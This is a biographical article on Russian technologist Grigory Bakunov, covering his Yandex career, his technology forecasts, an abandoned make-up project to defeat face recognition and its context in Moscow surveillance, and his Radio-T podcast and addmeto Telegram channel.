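# Grigory Bakunov: from Yandex technology director to Telegram commentator

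## Early programming work and career at Yandex

Grigory Bakunov, known online as bobuk, is a Russian programmer and technology manager. He was director of technology dissemination at Yandex, the Russian internet company best known for its search engine. Outside the company, Russian speakers know him mainly as a commentator. He co-hosts Radio-T, a technology podcast that has ranked first on Apple Podcasts' technology chart for Moldova and fourth on its chart for Belarus. He also founded addmeto, a technology news channel on the messaging app Telegram.

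In the early 1990s a company named Arkadia developed software that could search full texts in Russian, and in 1993 Ilya Segalovich and Arkady Volozh coined the name "Yandex" for the technology. The website opened in 1997 and Yandex became a standalone company in 2000, according to O'Reilly's *Ilya Segalovich*. In May 2011 it raised $1.3 billion on the NASDAQ in New York, the biggest stock market debut by an internet company since Google's in 2004. Two years later Yandex (2013) reported about five billion searches a month from almost 100 million users, and in January 2015 its search engine generated 51.2% of all search traffic in Russia. By then search was only part of the business. *The limits of compromise* (Dergacheva, 2022) traces how the company grew from a search engine into a set of digital services. Bakunov's job was part of that expansion, which required someone to work out which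 new technologies could become services.

The company was also under political pressure. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that from 2014 Yandex had to restrict its news page to media registered with the state's media watchdog. Lev Gershenzon, the founder of Yandex News, and Yelena Kolmanovskaya, its first editor-in-chief, both left. Tatyana Isayeva, who headed the news service, later moved to the opposition-minded television channel Dozhd. Dergacheva argues that Yandex's policy of accommodating the Kremlin eventually divided the company. In 2024 it split into a Russian arm, which kept the name and most of the revenues, employees and services, and an international division under Volozh, according to The Bell.

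### Published code and Yandex.Islands

Bakunov has published some of his own code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. In May 2018 his page listed six popular projects, including holybooks, the Bible as machine-readable data; ruhdtv-plex, a Python add-on for the media software Plex; and kittycheck, a small JavaScript project. He also kept a copy of 7XX-rfc, another programmer's joke standard. Web servers answer requests with three-digit codes, such as 404 for a missing page, and 7XX-rfc proposes a new series of codes for developers' mistakes.

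These are mostly small things, and by 2018 he was adding little to them. GitHub counted ten public contributions from him in the preceding year. One was a bug report that month that somebody else's project, peerdium, did not work in Apple's Safari browser. The count is a poor measure of what he may have written inside Yandex, because a company's internal code does not normally appear on a public page.

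A proposed specification for Yandex.Islands is the project that connects the page to his employer. Other users had marked it as a favourite 144 times and made 45 copies to work on, more than for any other project on the list except one.

Islands was an attempt to let people finish a task without leaving the search page. Segalovich presented it in Moscow on 16 May 2013. Search engines already showed "rich snippets" under a site's name, such as an author's photograph or a star rating. According to The Moscow Times' *New Yandex Feature Could Give Some Websites an Advantage* (2013), Islands would make results interactive, so that a user could buy a cinema ticket or book a doctor's appointment on the search page. Yandex reasoned that many people search because they want to do something, such as pay a bill or check in for a flight, and that a list of links only partly helps them do it.

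Yandex launched the feature first in Turkey, in June 2013. Its announcement there added restaurant reservations to the list of uses (Yandex, 2013). On 26 July, Yandex released a test version with the first interactive answers and promised to add more gradually (Yandex, 2013). Parcel tracking was among the examples.

Taras Sharov, who headed the project, said Yandex would supply the platform and site owners would fill it with content. Search Engine Journal's *Yandex Islands* describes search results that would show what a website could do, whereas earlier additions had only helped users judge whether the site was relevant. Such an arrangement needs a common format, because a search engine cannot turn the booking forms of a cinema and a clinic into working blocks if each site describes its form in its own way.

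That is presumably where a specification was needed, though the word "proposal" on Bakunov's page does not show how much of his version Yandex adopted. Publishing the specification also does not make him the inventor of Islands, since Segalovich was the public face of Islands and Sharov ran it.

### Director of technology dissemination

Press coverage identifies Bakunov as директор по распространению технологий, which English-language outlets usually translate as director of "technology distribution". He held the post by 22 August 2017, when ict.az's *The colleague of "Yandex" came up with a makeup deceiving the algorithms* used the title in a story about his side project, make-up meant to defeat face recognition. EWDN's *Top Yandex engineer develops anti-facial recognition techology* used the same title and noted that he had taken time from his day job to work on the make-up. ForkLog's *Yandex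 Technology Distribution Executive Praises the Blockchain Technology* gives a slightly different version of the title in its coverage of a talk at a December conference.

Bakunov described his work as a director at Yandex in a lecture to a winter school at ITMO University in St Petersburg, acknowledging that his title "may sound strange". He said that every few years he took up a new project, topic or piece of research and turned it into a self-contained technology or business. He then supported the product and developed it with its team for a couple of years before leaving it to run without him and starting on a new technology. The lecture's latest examples date from 2019. The ITMO News report of it covers his career at Yandex but does not give his earlier employers or the year he joined.

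The "dissemination" in the title seems to have been mostly internal. The director took a technology from the people who had studied it to a team that could run it as a business. Bakunov claimed a share in building the product but not in inventing what he worked on, since the cycle starts from existing research or an existing topic. He presented the job as part technology and part entrepreneurship, or more briefly as "I do my best".

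A director who starts a new product only every few years, and supports each one for a couple of years, will work on a handful in a decade. He also has to hand each one over at about the point where it can continue without him, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell how much of the mature product is his work.

### Alice and Yandex.Health

ITMO News names the voice assistant Alice and the health service Yandex.Health as two of his latest projects at the time. It does not say whether he contributed the original idea, the code, the management or some mixture to either. Both were products of whole teams. Readers can, however, compare his description with how each project fared.

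Alice is Yandex's voice assistant, similar to Amazon's Alexa. It began as one of several new projects and is now central to the company's plans. In July 2026 Yandex combined its teams into a single structure around the assistant, by then named Alice AI, under Dmitry Timko, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» объединяет команды вокруг «Алисы AI» и назначает нового руководителя «Поиска»* (2026).

Two months later the company presented an experimental language model, Alice AI Foundation LLM. It has a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes any given piece of text. The active part has 80 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026) describes this figure as relatively small. If the aim was a technology that could continue on its own,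 Alice met it. Other people built the language model and carried out the reorganisation, however, and neither shows how much Bakunov contributed years before.

Yandex.Health fits the start of the cycle better than the end. Yandex had noticed in its own data that health-related queries were rising and that health had become the most searched topic on mobile devices. At the launch, the company said it had responded with a mobile application that let people in Russia consult a doctor wherever they lived. The topic had become a product with its own name, much as Bakunov said his projects did.

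Yandex had treated telemedicine, or remote medical consultation, as an experimental business since 2016. In September 2024 it announced that it was selling the service to Genotek, a genetic research company. Interfax's *Yandex selling telemedicine division to Genotek* (2024) reported that the buyer would get the mobile app, the web version and the right to use the trademark for 18 months. The parties did not disclose the price. Yandex said that any health service "requires serious expertise and attention" and that the sale would help keep this one running for patients and doctors.

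## Technology forecasts and the face recognition project

While still at Yandex, Bakunov spoke publicly about technologies well beyond the products he worked on. Two of his talks, one probably from 2015 and one from 2020, contain forecasts old enough to check. In 2017 he wrote on Telegram about his make-up project, which brought him press coverage in Russian and English.

### Blockchain and the internet of things

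At the Feedback conference on 23 December, Bakunov named blockchain, the internet of things and AI among the major trends of the next few years. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported the talk without giving the year. The year was probably 2015, because the site numbered the article before another report in which a speaker expected 2016 to be the year of blockchain. If so, Bakunov already had his director's title about 20 months before the August 2017 coverage of his make-up project.

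A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, with no single owner in control. Its best-known use is the digital currency bitcoin. Bakunov called bitcoin "a concept around money" and said the interesting part was the underlying technology, which could also support systems unrelated to money. He expected the whole financial technology industry to use blockchain extensively in the following year.

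That was too fast, at least for Russia. According to ForkLog's later report, the Russian central bank was still only planning to let financial organisations store transaction data on a blockchain. It had set up a working group in September 2015, which left little time for a whole industry to adopt the technology by the end of 2016. Bakunov's optimism was not unusual, though, as everyone at the forum covered in that report spoke well of blockchain.

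Bakunov's forecast about AI was less accurate. He said developers could use blockchain "as a substrate for data transmission within an AI system" and that the idea was "about to work the next year", but it did not catch on. Companies train and run the large AI models of 2026 in data centres, where data travel over ordinary networks.

He was more careful about the internet of things. He disliked the phrase, which people applied to any gadget with a connection. He had six Wi-Fi light bulbs at home and sensors under the bathroom sink to warn him of a flood, but he didn't think these counted. He reserved the term for a home in which every object exchanged signals, down to shirts and spoons that could report whether they were clean. He estimated that his own home held 5,000 to 10,000 such objects, so a block of a thousand flats would hold up to ten million, and he said nobody was even trying to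 solve the problem of connecting them. He set no date for this, but his caution has held up better than his enthusiasm for blockchain, since homes in 2026 have plenty of connected lamps and sensors but objects like spoons remain unconnected.

### The 2020 lecture

Bakunov lectured at ITMO University on the first day of its winter school, which drew more than 180 bachelor's and master's students from 43 Russian regions, according to the university. The date was almost certainly early 2020, since one of the school's team project topics was "Coronavirus Plague Inc" and the university lists the report on the lecture as "Yandex's Grigory Bakunov on 2020's Tech Trends".

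His main idea was that "the Internet is aging fast". ITMO News reported that he expected the average internet user to be 31 by 2023, because more older people were coming online. He had recently found his mother on a Skype call with three other people, using a feature she had worked out how to pay for. But he also said the average was already over 30, up from between 22 and 25 two decades earlier, so he was predicting almost no further change. His practical advice was more useful. He said older users see less well and tire sooner, so websites needed larger type, stronger contrast and less text.

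Shopping by voice was Bakunov's main example of how ageing would change business. Most people who say "Alexa, buy batteries" specify neither brand nor quantity, so Amazon's assistant has to choose both. He said that Amazon could make a margin of 100% on Chinese batteries and 400% on its own. (He must have meant a mark-up on cost, since a margin cannot exceed the price.) He added that IKEA sold the most batteries in 2017, Amazon drew level in 2018, and Amazon led the American market in 2019.

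ITMO News gives no source for these rankings, and even if they are correct, they do not show that people ordered the batteries by voice, because Amazon also sells through its website. The age pattern he cited is weak support too. He said that children under 12 and adults over 40 were the keenest users of voice messages and that people aged 20 to 24 hardly used them, but leaving a message for a relative is a different habit from buying something through a speaker. He did not say what share of sales voice would reach or by what year, and the forecast could still prove right or wrong. His point about the choice of brand holds however many people buy by voice, because someone who asks a speaker for batteries, instead of comparing products on a screen, lets the company that runs the speaker choose the brand.

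In health technology, Bakunov expected people to stop counting calories and steps and focus on nutrition and the timing of sleep. He argued that ageing users had understood that sport would not save them and that healthy eating offered a slightly better chance. His evidence was mostly personal. He owned three sleep-tracking devices, and when he asked audiences who had slept enough, fewer people raised their hands in older groups. The forecast looks half right, since fitness watches now commonly track sleep but still count steps.

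Bakunov's claims about AI were sounder. He told the students that an advanced technology reaches ordinary people about once every 15 years. He said big data had done so in the early 2000s and AI was doing so then, which meant that any business could apply something that at first seemed extremely complex. Two examples are too few to establish a 15-year cycle, but his conclusion that any business could use AI has held, and he reached it more than two years before the release of ChatGPT made it obvious. By 2026 a company with no AI specialists can use a language model over the internet and pay according to usage.

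He also predicted that all major inventions would come from combining two technologies, and gave Yandex's taxi service and its driverless vehicles as a possible example. This prediction is too broad to test, because almost any invention draws on more than one technology.

His starkest forecast was that more than half of today's professions would die out within 30 years, or by about 2050. ITMO News calls it "a discouraging prognosis" without saying whose it was. It is too early to judge the forecast. At an even pace, roughly one profession in ten would have disappeared by 2026, but Bakunov did not say the pace would be even. Employment figures would be a poor test because they measure how many people are in work. A profession can lose most of its workers without dying out, and a small one can disappear without much effect on the total. Bakunov also advised that the most important skill would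 be learning new things quickly, which does not depend on the exact fraction of professions lost.

### Make-up against cameras

The make-up project came as face recognition was becoming a public worry in Russia. *The end of privacy* (Turovsky, 2016), an investigation for the news site Meduza, described FindFace, a mobile app that could find a stranger's page on the social network VKontakte from a photograph taken in the street. Some people had used it for art projects, and others to bully women who appeared in pornography. The city of Moscow was also building its own system. By May 2017 it had connected more than 3,500 cameras to a central data store, and in September it linked more than 3,000 to face recognition, according to OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022).

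Bakunov wrote on Telegram that different people used face recognition for various purposes and that "it's impossible to move around Moscow avoiding cameras". He gave this as his reason for devising a service that would design a unique make-up pattern for each user. According to ict.az, the software started from a photograph and used a genetic algorithm, which generates many variations and keeps the best, to search for an image as unlike the original as possible. A make-up artist then turned the result into a plan and applied it to a model's face.

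Bakunov said that the algorithm was "easy but effective" and that a few lines on the face were enough to trick smart cameras. Then he closed the project. EWDN quoted him as saying that "the chance that someone might use it for nefarious purposes was too high", since the make-up could deceive banks and the police. ict.az reported that he cited his conscience. Novaya Gazeta published an article about the closed project on 18 July 2017, about two months before Moscow switched on face recognition across its street cameras.

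The claim that the make-up worked comes from Bakunov himself. Neither EWDN nor ict.az mentions an outside test, a failure rate or the names of the systems he tried. Yuri Malkov, a developer of face recognition algorithms, told OVD-Info that the software compares two images and estimates how likely they are to show the same person. The missing details matter because make-up has to lower that estimate enough to defeat a particular system, and success against one system is little evidence that it would work against another.

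Face recognition systems also improve. Anton Maltsev, another developer, told OVD-Info that medical masks disrupted face recognition in shops during the pandemic until engineers retrained the software, which took a month or two. In a 2021 Moscow case, the police file on the activist Dmitry Ivanov recorded a similarity score of 77.87% even though he was wearing a mask. Experts still disagree about how well anti-surveillance make-up works, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. One expert, John Magee of Clark University, pointed out that anyone who wears it in the street will attract attention.

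### The case for protection from surveillance

In February 2020 a group of Moscow students and artists took up the idea that Bakunov had dropped. Their campaign, Sledui ("Follow"), encouraged people to protest against the city's cameras by painting their faces in bold patterns. The network had over 170,000 cameras by then, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Activists Protest Widespread Facial Recognition With Face Paint* (2020), which also mentioned Bakunov's 2017 project. The Moscow Times' *Activists Protest Facial Recognition in Moscow* (2020) reported that more than 100,000 cameras had face recognition.

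The activists' main complaint was about consent. In its manifesto, Sledui asked why the authorities had made the decision about citizens without involving them, and demanded to know who would receive their data, when, and for what use. The group wanted make-up to protect people "for a few minutes", but admitted that it had no exact criteria for what worked and was learning by trial and error. The paint was mainly a symbol of disagreement, whether or not it fooled a camera, so the campaign did not need Bakunov's algorithm.

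On 9 February several members met outside the presidential administration to paint their faces before a march through central Moscow. RFE/RL (2020) reported that police detained them in less than 20 minutes. The paint made the protesters easy to find without cameras. The organiser, Katrin Nenasheva, then cancelled that afternoon's lecture on evasive face paint to protect those due to attend.

Bakunov's fear of misuse has some support. In August 2026 Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said that a face recognition system called Sfera, which operates in 60 Russian regions, had led to the detention of more than 30,000 people on the federal wanted list in a year. The figure comes from *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*, a report by the state outlet Vesti.ru, and Sobyanin was leading his party's election list at the time. Even if the figure is too high,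 some of those people will have been dangerous, and a service that hid faces would have helped them.

The worry about banks is harder to follow, because make-up that hides a thief's identity does not supply a new one and so would not by itself let the thief into somebody else's account. It might help the thief walk past a branch's cameras without being recognised.

The activists' fears came true. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political persecution, counted at least 454 detentions in 2021 made after a protest had ended, 363 of them connected with a single rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. It attributed the increase in such detentions to face recognition and the monitoring of social networks. In 2022 police used the Moscow cameras to find men avoiding mobilisation for the war in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders*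 (2022) cites reports of at least seven detentions in a month. According to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*, Reuters later interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the Moscow metro, and officers had told 28 of them that they had been identified by biometrics.

In August 2019 a man named Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist, and the authorities used face recognition against him. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2023) records a violation of his rights to private life and free expression. The court considered the use of his data "particularly intrusive" because his protest was peaceful and endangered nobody.

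Given what Bakunov knew in July 2017, his decision was reasonable. The cameras had not yet been used against protesters on a large scale, and he could not have sold the make-up to people who wanted privacy while refusing it to thieves. But his stated reason assumes that deceiving the police is harmful in itself, which became much harder to accept once the police began using the cameras to find demonstrators and men avoiding the draft. Withholding the service also did less to prevent misuse than it might seem, because he had told the public roughly how it worked and other projects, such as CV Dazzle, were already exploring fashion as camouflage.

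A better argument against release is that the make-up might have failed the people who most needed it. Protesters who trusted an untested pattern could have taken risks they would otherwise have avoided. Police have also learned to look for disguises. In April 2026, officers in St Petersburg stopped a rock singer whom the system had mistaken for the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition System to Track Ukrainians Wanted for Arrest*, one officer touched his face and hair to check for make-up or a wig.

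## Leaving Yandex, Radio-T and the addmeto channel

Bakunov was still at Yandex when he lectured at ITMO University in early 2020, and he has since left. The reports on his talks and his make-up project all predate his departure, so they don't include its date, the reason for it, or what he did for a living afterwards.

### Radio-T

Radio-T is a roughly weekly show with five hosts, listed under online names: Umputun, Bobuk, Gray, Ksenks and Alek.sys. Umputun also writes a technical blog and in March 2022 posted there about an attempt to bring back the podcasts of Echo of Moscow, a radio station that had closed that month.

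Radio-T's hosts rarely miss a week. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Радио-Т* dates episode 918 to 13 July 2024, and Apple Podcasts' *Technology* page for Uzbekistan dates episode 1000 to 14 February 2026, so the show released 82 more episodes in 83 weeks. At one a week, a thousand episodes take just over 19 years, which would put the first at the end of 2006, or earlier if the hosts used to skip more weeks. These dates don't show when Bakunov joined.

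A typical episode lasts about two hours. The hosts discuss a few news items, finish with topics from listeners, and publish a log of the chat alongside the audio. My Podcast Data lists Neon as a sponsor of episode 928, from September 2024.

By February 2026 much of the news was about AI. The hosts spent the first 40 minutes of episode 1000 on the anniversary, and four of the five items that followed concerned AI tools or their effects. The longest, at about 25 minutes, was titled "Spotify programmers no longer write by hand". A week later the hosts discussed two new language models, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and judged the AI chip company Taalas "very fast, but very stupid for now". But the show is for people who write code, and the hosts spent far longer, nearly 48 minutes, on a painful move to a new version of the software that connects programs written in Go to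 the MongoDB database.

None of this can be credited to Bakunov in particular. The episode notes list the topics but not who argued what, and Apple Podcasts names him only as a host of the show as a whole, so he may not have taken part in either episode.

Radio-T has ranked high on podcast charts in several countries. It was first on Apple's technology chart for Uzbekistan on about 22 February 2026 and fourth in Belarus on Apple Podcasts on about 5 February. It has also ranked first and third in Moldova, and third in Montenegro on Apple Podcasts' *Tehnologija* page, but these rankings are undated. A separate feed of old Radio-T episodes reached fifth place in Armenia, according to Apple Podcasts.

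These chart positions are poor evidence of a large audience. The Uzbek page's nine top episodes included a one-minute recording from 2008 and two Portuguese-language bulletins about Telegram from October 2019, so an episode probably doesn't need many listeners to get onto that chart. None of the charts covers Russia.

### addmeto

A Telegram channel lets its owner send posts directly to subscribers, which suits someone who wants to comment on the news without an editor. Bakunov was already writing on Telegram in 2017. EWDN quoted his posts about the make-up project but did not name the channel, so it is unclear whether they appeared on addmeto.

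Bakunov's posts reached readers abroad wherever he published them. The EWDN article, which had first appeared in Russia Beyond The Headlines, another English-language outlet, relied on his own words and photograph, so its readers got the story much as he had told it.
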